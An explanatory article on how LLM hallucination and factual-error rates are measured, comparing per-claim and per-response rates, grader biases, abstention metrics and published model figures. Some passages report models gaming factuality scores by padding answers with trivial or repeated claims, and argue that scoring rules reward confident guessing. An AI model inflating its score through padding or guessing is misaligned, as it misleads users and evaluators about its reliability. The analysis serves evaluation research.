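F1@K, which was meant to discourage models from gaming precision, can reward this padding even more. With K = 18, the original response scores 0.57 and the padded one 0.95, because the easy claims raise both precision and recall.

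Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect precision score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They also found that models trained to produce obvious or repetitive text could score over 80% without conveying substantial knowledge. To prevent this, before grading they drop any claim that follows from another they have kept, and give little or no weight to claims that are true of almost anyone, such as that the subject is a person.

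Even without deliberate cheating, a model that opens every answer with well-known background will have a lower claim-level error rate than a terse model that makes the same mistakes. The background may help a beginner, but it doesn't make the rest of the answer more reliable.

### Unsupported and false claims

A grader that finds no evidence for a claim hasn't shown that the claim is false. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims from model responses against Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for 42%. The error rate is 2.8% if only contradicted claims count as errors, 45% if inconclusive claims count too, and 4.9% if inconclusive claims are excluded.

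Some of the inconclusive claims were too vague to check, such as one about an unnamed review article. For others, the search results didn't mention part of the claim. The 45% therefore partly measures how well the search worked. Song and colleagues nevertheless merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category for their automated score, because so few claims were contradicted.

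Jafari and colleagues likewise give credit only for claims that their retrieved documents support. By that standard, 61% to 71% of the claims in six models' LongFact responses were errors. For biographies the range was 86% to 94%, compared with 41.7% for ChatGPT in Min and colleagues' manual check from 2023. The retrieved documents probably covered too few of the facts, since it is unlikely that all six models, most of them newer than that version of ChatGPT, were so much worse at writing biographies.

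The definition of an error can also change whether a method appears to work. The clinical study of multi-agent systems compared DeepSeek-V4.1-flash working alone with a panel of three copies and a moderator. On medical exam questions, the average share of contradicted claims fell from 5.6% to 4.9% with the panel, while the share that no source could confirm or refute rose from 14.7% to 17.4%. The panel's reasoning was slightly more reliable than the single model's if only contradictions count as errors, but less reliable if unverifiable claims count too.

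### Similar graders, different error rates

Developers often rate graders by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims the grader accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Suppose 10% of a model's claims are unsupported. Grader A accepts 90% of the supported claims and rejects 60% of the unsupported ones, while grader B accepts 60% and rejects 90%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 75%, but the measured error rate is 15% with A and 45% with B.

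*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five automated graders with human labels. On one set of summaries, GPT-4 Turbo and a smaller model, MiniCheck-RoBERTa, had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the error rate by 12.3 percentage points and MiniCheck-RoBERTa overestimated it by 11.2. When one wrong claim made a whole summary count as wrong, the gaps grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points.

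A grader that is better at judging single claims can be worse at estimating the overall rate. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately than a combination of methods built on the LLaMA model. However, most of ChatGPT's mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, which pushed its estimate up, while the combination erred in both directions and its mistakes largely cancelled out. For ChatGPT's own biographies, which people had scored at 58.3%, the combination estimated 58.7% and ChatGPT 65.1%. For PerplexityAI's biographies, ChatGPT was closer, with an estimate less than a point off, while the combination's was about ten points too low.

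A fair comparison therefore requires using the same grader for every model, but that may not be enough. When GPT-4 Turbo graded a set of news summaries, its estimates of the error rates were off by 7.3 points for small models and only 0.8 points for large ones. Godbole and Jia also found that graders tend to miss small errors in text copied closely from a source and to reject correct paraphrases, so a model's writing style can affect its score.

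Evaluators can correct for a grader's mistakes if people label a sample of its verdicts. If the grader catches a share s of wrong claims and wrongly flags a share f of correct ones, and the true error rate is p, then the measured rate is m = sp + f(1 − p). Rearranging gives p = (m − f)/(s − f). For grader A, p is (15% − 10%)/(60% − 10%), or 10%. Both s and f have to be measured on similar material, because Godbole and Jia found that they varied widely between datasets.

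### GPT-5 on LongFact and FActScore

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported claim-level error rates on prompts from LongFact and FActScore. To grade the responses, OpenAI used its earlier model o3, which listed the relevant claims in each response, then searched the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure. The GPT-5 figures below are for the model's reasoning version.

| Model | Web browsing | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, people and things | FActScore, biographies |
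|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | yes | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| o3 | yes | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | no | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| o3 | no | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| GPT-4o | no | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |

OpenAI found errors in at most 1% of GPT-5's claims when the model could browse. The system card reports "over 5 times fewer factual errors" than o3, which holds for the error rates in every column, with or without browsing. The reduction in errors per response also depends on how many claims each model made. If GPT-5's biographies contained twice as many claims as o3's, the number of errors per biography fell only about threefold with browsing.

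GPT-5 looks less impressive next to older models that don't reason before answering. When the models couldn't browse, OpenAI measured slightly lower error rates for GPT-4o than for GPT-5 on both parts of LongFact, but a higher rate on biographies. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) shows the same pattern for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o may have known the LongFact subjects better, or it may have made fewer or safer claims, and the claim-level rate doesn't show which.

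These results also don't show how often a whole answer was free of errors. OpenAI doesn't report how many claims each response contained in these tests, although it did publish response-level rates for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. In Min and colleagues' study, GPT-4's biographies contained about 61 facts each. If GPT-5's biographies each contained 60 claims and 1% of all the claims were false, between 1% and 60% of the biographies would contain an error, depending on how the errors were distributed. If errors were independent, about 45% would.

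OpenAI's 1% is the share of claims that were incorrect according to a search of the whole web, while FActScore's 41.7% for ChatGPT in 2023 is the share that Wikipedia didn't support. The two figures therefore don't show that errors became 40 times rarer.

When error rates are this low, grading mistakes can make up much of the measured rate. If o3, as the grader, wrongly flagged 0.5% of correct claims, about half of a measured 1% error rate would be grading mistakes. In a separate check of claims from ChatGPT conversations, people agreed with OpenAI's automated grader 75% of the time. After examining the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than people did. The fivefold gap between the error rates of GPT-5 and o3 is large enough that it probably reflects a real improvement, but the difference between 0.7% and 0.9% could easily come from grading mistakes.

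### When to count claims

A claim-level rate gives credit for partly correct answers. Min and colleagues compare two biographies, one with 66.7% of its facts supported and the other with 10%. An all-or-nothing rule would fail both, even though the first is far more useful. Scoring whole sentences has the same problem, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

Claim-level grading also shows where the errors are. An editor can correct one wrong date and keep the rest of the paragraph, and a developer can find out which subjects the model makes more errors on. ChatGPT's score, for example, fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

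Grading individual claims also provides more data, since 100 responses with 30 claims each give 3,000 verdicts instead of 100. These verdicts carry less information than 3,000 independent ones because errors cluster within responses. To estimate the equivalent number of independent verdicts, statisticians divide the number of claims by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of claims per response and ρ is the within-response correlation. If ρ is 0.2, the 3,000 verdicts count as about 440 independent ones, which is still far more than 100.

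The main objection to counting errors per claim is that every claim counts the same. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) illustrates this with a question about how many planets the solar system has. A response that answers "nine" gets the same score as one that answers "eight" but mixes up the order of Venus and Earth. Weighting claims by importance would give the two responses different scores. If the number of planets counts five times as much as each of nine other claims, getting only that number wrong gives a weighted error rate of 36%, while getting only one of the other claims wrong gives 7%.

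Choosing the weights is difficult. Jafari and colleagues have a model rate how relevant and how central each fact is, and *MAD-Fact* (2025) gives more weight to facts that more of its reference models mention. Both approaches measure a fact's prominence, which can differ from the harm an error would do. Few models may mention a rare drug interaction, but it could be the most important line in the answer for a patient taking both drugs.

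Another approach is to judge the main answer separately from its details. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) tested 17 models on 827 questions in Arabic. People labeled each response as hallucinated or not. Among the responses labeled not hallucinated, they also marked those that addressed the main question but added invented facts.

Omissions are harder to deal with because a missing warning is not a claim. Min and colleagues recommend publishing, alongside the score, the average number of facts per response and the share of questions a model declines. In their automated comparison, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores, but GPT-4 wrote 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT wrote 37. At equal precision, that means about 65% more correct facts per biography from GPT-4 and about 65% more errors.

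## Errors per response

The response-level error rate is the share of responses with at least one error. It suits users who rely on a whole answer, such as a tenant who sends a landlord a letter that a chatbot drafted.

Published rates differ in the kind of error they count. Suppose a grader reads 100 responses and finds that 40 contain at least one claim the evidence does not support, 15 contain at least one claim the evidence contradicts, and 6 contain at least one major error, meaning one that could seriously mislead the reader. The response-level error rate is 40%, 15% or 6%, depending on the kind of error counted. If contradicted claims also count as unsupported, and the same grader judges the same claims, the rate for contradicted claims cannot exceed the rate for unsupported ones. Likewise, the rate for major errors cannot exceed the rate for errors of any size.

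A grader's false alarms matter more at the response level than at the claim level. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of correct claims, it adds at most one percentage point to the claim-level error rate. But it will flag about 18% of error-free 20-claim responses, assuming its mistakes are independent.

### ChatGPT conversations in August 2025

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it graded the model on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, as well as on the public tests described earlier. Both the models and the automated grader could browse the web. The first three columns of figures below come from *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. GPT-5 Thinking is the reasoning version and GPT-5 Main is the faster one.

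| Model | Wrong claims | Correct claims per response | Responses with a major error | Responses with any error, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 4.8% | 29% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 22.0% | 70% |
| GPT-5 Main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 11.6% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 20.6% | 66% |

The last column applies the independence formula, which uses the total number of claims per response. That total is the number of correct claims divided by the share of claims that are correct. For o3, it is 7.7/0.873, or about 8.8 claims.

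o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o when measured by wrong claims but slightly worse when measured by responses with a major error, most likely because its responses were longer. It made about one more claim per response than GPT-4o, which made about 7.8. The independence formula alone predicts that o3 would have errors in about 6% more of its responses than GPT-4o, and the measured gap in major errors was 7%.

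Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of responses behind the chart. With separate random samples, the difference between 22.0% and 20.6% would need about 6,600 responses from each model to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The difference between 12.7% and 12.9% would need more than 200,000 independent claims from each. The reversal shows how easily two close models can switch rank, but it is weak evidence about which is more reliable.

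The measured response-level rates are far below the independence predictions, partly because the two measures count different errors. OpenAI counts a claim as wrong if it contains a minor or major error, but counts a response only if it contains a major one. Clustering of errors could also explain part of the gap. If errors were independent, o3's response-level rate of 22.0% would imply that about 22% of its wrong claims contained major errors, and GPT-5 Thinking's rate of 4.8% would imply about 14%. If errors cluster, both shares are higher. The chart doesn't show what share of responses had an error of any size, so it can't be used to separate the two explanations. For GPT-5 Thinking, that share could be from 4.8% to 34%.

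The severity limit also affects how large the improvement looks. GPT-5 Thinking's share of wrong claims was 65% lower than o3's, and its share of responses with a major error was 78% lower. The response-level rate usually falls by less than the claim-level rate, but here it fell by more, so major errors probably declined faster than minor ones, which neither percentage alone would show.

### The same model in December 2025

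Four months later, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and published new figures for the older models too. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the same two measures, the share of claims with a factual error and the share of responses with at least one major error. Lyubimova, in an article about the card, gives these values:

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
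| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

In August, 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its responses contained major errors. By December, its claim-level error rate had fallen by three quarters, while its response-level rate had risen by half. OpenAI notes that it tests the latest versions of older models, whose results may "vary slightly" from those at launch, but the fall in the claim-level rate is more than a slight variation.

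In August, GPT-5 Thinking made about 7.5 claims per response, so 100 responses contained about 34 wrong claims. About five of those responses had a major error. In December, seven of every 100 responses had a major error. If responses were the same length as in August, those 100 contained only about eight wrong claims, and nearly all of them would have had to be major errors, each in a different response. This is possible, but very different from the pattern in August.

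A change in how the grader listed claims would explain the fall more naturally. If it found 30 claims per response in December instead of 7.5, an error rate of 1.1% would mean about 33 wrong claims per 100 responses, the same as before. Alternatively, the grader may have stopped counting minor errors. The August card defines a wrong claim as one with "minor or major errors", while the December card refers only to "a factual error".

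Neither change explains why the response-level rate rose. The prompts may have become harder, the grader may have become better at finding major errors, or OpenAI may have started counting less serious errors as major. The card mentions no change to the prompts, the grader or the browsing tool. The 1.1% is close to the 0.7% to 1.0% that the model scored in August on public prompts in OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, which used a different procedure to extract and check claims. OpenAI may have adopted a similar procedure for ChatGPT prompts, but this is a guess.

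From GPT-5 Thinking in August to GPT-5.2 Thinking in December, the claim-level rate fell by 82% and the response-level rate rose by 21%. Neither change is useful evidence about the models. Comparing models within the December card is much safer, and GPT-5.2 did better there than both predecessors on both measures. OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as on par with its predecessors or slightly better.

### How the unit gets lost

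OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), the launch announcement, reports that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1. That reduction applies only to users who have web search turned on, for whom the share of responses with errors fell from 8.8% to 6.1%. Without search, the share fell from 12.7% to 12.0%, or by about 6%.

"Answers without errors" in the announcement probably means answers without major errors, because the 8.8% of GPT-5.1 responses with errors matches Lyubimova's figure for responses with a major error. If so, a response that got a minor date wrong would count as free of errors.

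OpenAI warns in the announcement that error rates per claim are much lower than these rates per response. Some press coverage left out this distinction. techboyis' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* (2025), a repost of a Mashable article, gives GPT-5.1 Thinking an "average hallucination rate" of 12.7%. This matches the share of GPT-5.1 answers that contained errors with search off. It also happens to match o3's rate in the August chart, but that rate was the share of claims that were wrong with browsing on. A reader who compared the two figures would conclude that GPT-5.1 was no more accurate than o3.

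The December card also reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing had a "hallucination rate" below 1% in each of five fields, including law, finance and news. If this is the share of wrong claims, as seems likely, the share of responses with at least one error could be many times higher.

### GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5

OpenAI reported GPT-5.4's improvement over GPT-5.2 in both units, using prompts from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false, and its responses were 18% less likely to contain any error.

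The improvement could be smaller per response than per claim for at least two reasons. First, the responses may have contained many errors to begin with, so removing a third of them left most faulty responses with at least one. If errors were independent and the responses were equally long, the two percentages would fit a drop from about 79% to 65% in the share of responses containing an error. Second, GPT-5.4 may have made more claims. If errors were rare, 22% more claims per response would turn a 33% improvement per claim into an 18% improvement per response. OpenAI doesn't give absolute rates or the number of claims, so a reader can't tell whether most of GPT-5.4's answers on these prompts contained an error.

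The choice of prompts may also favor the newer model. If GPT-5.2 wrote many of the answers that users flagged, the test would contain unusually many questions that GPT-5.2 in particular gets wrong. A different model could do better on those questions without being more accurate in general.

The gap between the units was apparently wider for GPT-5.5. According to the newsletter writer karozieminski, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows that individual claims were right about 23% more often than with GPT-5.4, but responses contained a mistake only 3% less often. karozieminski attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more factual claims in each response.

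Taken literally, the 23% figure could be true only if fewer than about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were right, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. It may instead mean that false claims became 23% less common. If so, and if errors were rare, GPT-5.5 would need to make about 26% more claims per response for the improvement per response to shrink to 3%. Someone who looks up one fact in each answer would then get most of the improvement, but someone who needs every fact to be right would hardly notice it.

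The publicised figures for GPT-5.5 Instant were all per claim. Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, reports 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged. The effect on the share of responses with an error depends on how many errors the old model made. If it averaged two independent errors per response and the length stayed the same, a 52.5% reduction would lower that share from about 86% to 61%, a relative drop of 29%. If it averaged one error in every ten responses, the relative drop would be about 51%.

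### Eight legal question-answering systems

OpenAI's charts don't show how many responses had one error, two errors or more. Das and colleagues published this breakdown for eight systems that answer legal questions. Each system uses one of two methods to retrieve passages of law and gives them to one of four language models, which writes the answer. The retrieval methods are BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and E5, which ranks them by similarity of meaning. The table covers five of the systems on 149 questions about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A claim counts as unsupported if the reference material contradicts it or doesn't back it up.

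| System | Claims per answer | Unsupported claims in total | Answers with one | Answers with two or more | Share of answers with any | Share if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Mixtral | 10.1 | 43 | 21 | 9 | 20.1% | 25% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 63 | 32 | 14 | 30.9% | 35% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 51 | 15 | 15 | 20.1% | 29% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 33 | 27 | 3 | 20.1% | 20% |
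| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 97 | 32 | 22 | 36.2% | 49% |

Three systems each had unsupported claims in 30 of their 149 answers, but the total number of such claims ranged from 33 to 51. With E5 and GPT-4, almost every faulty answer had a single unsupported claim, and the independence formula predicts nearly the right number of faulty answers. With BM25 and GPT-5, half of the faulty answers had two or more unsupported claims, so the formula predicts too many.

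Clustering was strongest in some of the worst systems. If the 97 unsupported claims from E5 and GPT-5 had fallen at random, fewer than one of the 149 answers would have had four or more, on average. Six answers did, including one with eight. Some of the clustering is due to length, since a long answer has more room for errors.

Two systems with nearly identical error counts can have different response-level error rates if one system's errors are clustered in fewer answers. On a second set of 168 questions, about civil law in French, the system combining BM25 with Llama made 154 unsupported claims and the one combining BM25 with Mixtral made 153. Llama's were spread over 77 answers (45.8%) and Mixtral's over 69 (41.1%). Mixtral's answers were also slightly longer, so the difference can't be due to Mixtral writing less.

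#### A reversal that depends on the average

On the GDPR questions, whether the ranking changes with the unit depends on how the claim-level rate is calculated. BM25 with GPT-4 had a higher response-level rate than BM25 with Mixtral, but Das and colleagues report a lower claim-level rate for it (2.9% versus 3.4%). Dividing the total number of unsupported claims by the total number of claims instead gives about 3.1% for GPT-4 and 2.9% for Mixtral, which makes Mixtral's rate lower on both units.

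Das and colleagues define the claim-level rate as a share of all claims, which suggests a pooled average, but their figures appear to be per-response averages. Mixtral's per-response average is higher than its pooled average because its shorter answers had a larger share of unsupported claims. The reversal described earlier still holds with pooled averages. BM25 with GPT-4 has a pooled claim-level rate of about 3.1%, compared with about 4.3% for E5 with Mixtral, but it has the higher response-level rate.

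#### Unsupported or contradicted

The definition of an error changed the rankings more than the choice of average did. E5 with GPT-5 had unsupported claims in 36.2% of its GDPR answers, the second-worst result of the eight systems. When only contradicted claims counted, its rate was 5.3%, the best of the eight. A law firm that deletes anything it can't trace to the statute would want to avoid this system, but a firm worried mainly about advice that conflicts with the statute might choose it.

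The two measures in this comparison are not consistent with each other, though. A claim that the evidence contradicts is also unsupported, so answers with a contradicted claim should never outnumber answers with an unsupported one. Yet for BM25 with GPT-5 on the French questions, 8.3% of answers had an unsupported claim and 16.6% had a contradicted one. The two measures come from different earlier methods, which probably extract or grade claims differently, so some of the change in position of E5 with GPT-5 may come from the grading rather than from the kind of error. E5 with GPT-5 had no such advantage on the French questions, where its rates were 22.0% and 20.8%.

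The same pattern and problem appear in a smaller test with 71 GDPR questions that a legal expert wrote. Among the E5 systems, GPT-4 had unsupported claims in fewer answers than GPT-5 (4.2% vs. 18.3%) but contradicted claims in more (18.3% vs. 12.7%). GPT-4's figures would be impossible if both measures used the same list of claims and the same judgements.

#### Who is asking

A response-level rate also depends on the mix of questions. Das and colleagues sorted the French questions by the kind of person likely to ask them. BM25 with Llama had unsupported claims in 26.2% of answers to legal experts' questions and 80.0% of answers to ordinary citizens' questions. Its overall rate was 45.8% because 104 of the 168 questions were expert questions. For BM25 with GPT-5, the rates were 11.7% for experts and 2.9% for citizens. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 35 citizens' questions.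 Still, a public advice service would learn little from the overall rates.

### Guarantees for a whole response

A developer can measure the response-level rate and also try to keep it below a chosen limit by deleting doubtful claims. Mohri and Hashimoto proposed a method for this, called conformal factuality, in 2024. It builds on conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set a margin of safety for new predictions.

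1. Collect responses to a sample of prompts, split them into claims, and have people mark each claim true or false.
2. Give every claim a confidence score, for example by asking the model the same question several times and counting how often the claim recurs.
3. For each response, record the score of its most confident false claim, or zero if it has none. Deleting every claim with that score or lower would make the response free of errors.
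4. Sort these recorded scores and choose one high enough to cover the desired share of responses.
5. In new responses, delete every claim that scores no higher than this threshold.

With m graded responses and a permitted response-level error rate of α, the threshold is the recorded score at position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, in ascending order. Suppose four of nine graded responses have no false claims, and the most confident false claims in the other five score 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. To limit errors to 20% of responses, the developer uses the eighth-lowest score, 0.70. A limit of 10% requires the ninth, 0.90, so the filter also deletes every claim that scores between 0.70 and 0.90, true or false. A limit of 5% would require a tenth score, which doesn't exist, so the method can guarantee that limit only by deleting every claim. Keeping any claims at that limit would require at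 least 19 graded responses.

The guarantee on the response-level error rate holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the filter then deletes more true claims. Suppose 2% of a model's claims are wrong, independently of one another, and the scores contain no information. To keep a response's chance of containing an error below 10%, the filter can keep only about five claims, so a 20-claim response would lose 15, nearly all of them true. With perfect scores, it would lose only the false ones. Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on biographies, short factual questions and mathematics problems, and could guarantee that 80% to 90% of responses were correct while keeping most of the original content.

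The guarantee is an average over prompts like those in the graded sample. If four in five prompts concern familiar subjects, a 90% guarantee could mean that 98% of responses on those subjects are free of errors, but only 58% of responses on obscure ones. The guarantee also depends on which responses happened to be in the sample. With 99 graded responses and a 10% limit, the actual error rate will typically be between about 7% and 13%.

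Cherian, Gibbs and Candès addressed two of these weaknesses later in 2024. Their method can make the guarantee hold for particular groups of prompts, such as those on one topic. It can also offer a weaker guarantee for prompts where meeting a strict one would mean deleting too much of the response. A user might then receive a fairly complete answer with a 70% guarantee instead of two sentences with a 90% guarantee. They also train the confidence scores so that the method keeps more claims.

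None of this protects against omissions. A filter that removes a true warning about a drug's side effects makes the response more dangerous without adding an error. An empty response always meets the guarantee.

### Do response-level rates punish long answers?

The main objection to counting errors per response is that it favours models that write less. In the legal systems, GPT-4 made 13.5 claims per answer with BM25 and 6.9 with E5. The pooled share of unsupported claims was almost the same, at 3.1% and 3.2%, but 30.9% of the BM25 answers and 20.1% of the E5 answers contained at least one unsupported claim. A developer who looked only at the response-level rate would choose E5 and lose nearly half of the supported claims.

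Systems with the same response-level error rate can also differ in how many supported claims they give. BM25 with GPT-5 and E5 with GPT-4 both had unsupported claims in 20.1% of answers, but the first gave about 17.6 supported claims per answer and the second about 6.7. Unless most of the extra claims were useless, the first system did considerably better.

One reply is that the extra risk is real, because a longer answer with the same share of wrong claims contains more of them, and someone who acts on all of it is more likely to act on a mistake. This is a good reason not to correct the response-level rate for length when estimating how errors will affect users. It is a much weaker reason for preferring the model that writes less, because users can ignore part of a long answer, while a short one may leave out information they could have used.

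Reporting the amount of correct content next to the error rate, as OpenAI did in its August 2025 chart, makes it much easier to tell whether errors fell because responses got shorter. GPT-5 Thinking gave 7.2 correct claims per response and o3 gave 7.7, so brevity explains little of the fall in major errors from 22.0% to 4.8%. GPT-5 Main, however, made about 16% fewer claims than GPT-4o. If errors were independent across claims, the share of responses with any error would fall from 66% for GPT-4o to 48% for GPT-5 Main, and about a third of that fall would come from the shorter responses. The announcements for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 don't include the amount of correct content, which makes their response-level improvements harder to interpret.

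Counting only major errors also helps long answers, since a trivial slip in one of 40 claims no longer makes the whole response count as wrong. But someone has to decide which errors are major, and that depends on the user. A wrong middle initial is minor in a biography but may be major in a court filing.

An evaluator can also ask every model for the same content, such as the six conditions for a valid contract or the side effects on an official list, and count a response as wrong if it gets any item wrong or leaves one out. Writing less then doesn't improve a model's score. This method works only when someone can list in advance what a good answer must contain, which rules out much of what people ask chatbots.

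## Questions the model declines to answer

Each response to a short factual question contains only one claim, so response length doesn't affect the comparison. If a model answers every question, its error rate per claim equals its error rate per response. But a model can also abstain, for example by replying that it doesn't know. The evaluator then has to decide whether to count abstentions in the denominator, and that choice can change which model has the lower error rate.

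### Four rates from the same answers

Suppose a model gets C questions right and W wrong, and abstains on A. The table below shows four rates calculated from these counts for two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short questions with one right answer each. The counts come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article for general readers. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong.

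| Rate | Formula | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right out of all questions (accuracy) | C/(C + W + A) | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong out of all questions | W/(C + W + A) | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong out of attempted questions | W/(C + W) | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong out of questions not answered correctly | W/(W + A) | 33% | 99% |

The model o4-mini scores slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy but worse on the other three rates. Per 100 questions, it gave two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones.

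The share of all questions that the model answers wrongly is the chance that asking it a question produces a false answer. Someone who already has an answer needs the share of attempted questions that were answered wrongly, because the model didn't abstain. Among questions the model doesn't answer correctly, the share it answers wrongly shows how often it gives a false answer instead of declining to answer.

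o4-mini's error rate is nearly three times gpt-5-thinking-mini's out of all questions, but only 1.4 times out of attempted ones. gpt-5-thinking-mini made fewer errors mostly because it attempted about half as many questions. When it did answer, it was still wrong more than half the time, so a user shouldn't trust its answers just because it often abstains.

### AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without web search, and are told in the prompt that abstaining is better than answering incorrectly. A grading model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.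 If the right answer is 24.8, for example, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

With P for the number of partially correct answers, the test has three main measures:

- accuracy, C/(C + P + W + A);
- the hallucination rate, W/(P + W + A);
- the Omniscience Index, 100 × (C − W)/(C + P + W + A).

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0.

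In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1. It removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones, cut the total to 3,000 and renamed the index the Net Score. It warns against comparing scores directly between versions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (September 2026) reports a hallucination rate of 15% for Google's Argon model. A month later, the model's rate on the new version was 4%.

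The table below shows four leading models on version 1.1, before Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November. Most of the figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The shares of wrong answers, Opus 5.5's accuracy and Fable 5.1's hallucination rate are approximations derived from the published figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong out of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net Score |
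|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4.5% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 |

Ranking these models by hallucination rate exactly reverses their ranking by accuracy. Of the two Google models, Carbon has the higher accuracy and Net Score, but Argon has the lower hallucination rate. Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same Net Score because Fable 5.1 gives 20 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones than Argon per 100 questions.

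### Why the hallucination rate is not the share of wrong answers

Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate of 69%, but most of its answers were correct. It got about 22% of all questions wrong, or about 24% of those it answered, leaving partial answers aside. The hallucination rate is much higher because its denominator excludes the 68% of questions that the model got right.

A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model's answers are reliable. In Jackson and colleagues' original results, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. These figures imply that GPT-5 got about 49% of all questions wrong and Haiku about 22%. Haiku abstained far more often, but when the models did answer, GPT-5 was wrong about 56% of the time and Haiku about 58%.

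The hallucination rate can also exaggerate a change between versions. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 72.6% on the original questions, up nine points from 63.6% for Fable 5. But accuracy also rose, from 65.4% to 67.2%, so the share of all questions answered wrongly rose by only about 1.8 points, from 22.0% to 23.8%. The index stayed level because the extra right and wrong answers cancelled out.

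A model's hallucination rate can rise because it gets more questions right. Suppose a model gets 68 questions right and 22 wrong, and abstains on 10. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, is 22/32, or 69%. If it then answers one of those 10 correctly, the rate rises to 22/31, or 71%, although the model has made no new errors.

This affects the company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, which gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the hallucination rate subtracted from 100%. In this example, the extra right answer adds 0.10 points for accuracy, but the higher hallucination rate subtracts 0.11, so the model's overall score falls slightly.

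The hallucination rate is still useful to developers who want a model to admit ignorance, because they need to know how it behaves when it doesn't have the answer, and accuracy alone doesn't measure that. A name such as "wrong answers when not correct" would be clumsier but would mislead fewer people.

### The argument that leaderboards reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that common scoring rules encourage models to make things up.

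1. Models can't know everything. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned.
2. Most influential tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".
3. Under that rule, a guess can gain a point and can't lose one. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while abstaining always scores zero.
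4. Developers train and select models to do well on these tests.

If all four are true, developers will tend to produce models that guess. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't help much while the main tests still reward guessing.

The third premise is simple arithmetic. As evidence for the second, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for abstaining, but possibly less than for a fair answer with false details.

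The fourth premise is harder to establish. Developers care about test scores, but the paper includes no experiment comparing how often the same model guesses when trained under two different scoring rules. OpenAI's example also shows that the pressure isn't overwhelming, since the company released a model that abstained on half of SimpleQA and scored slightly lower on accuracy as a result.

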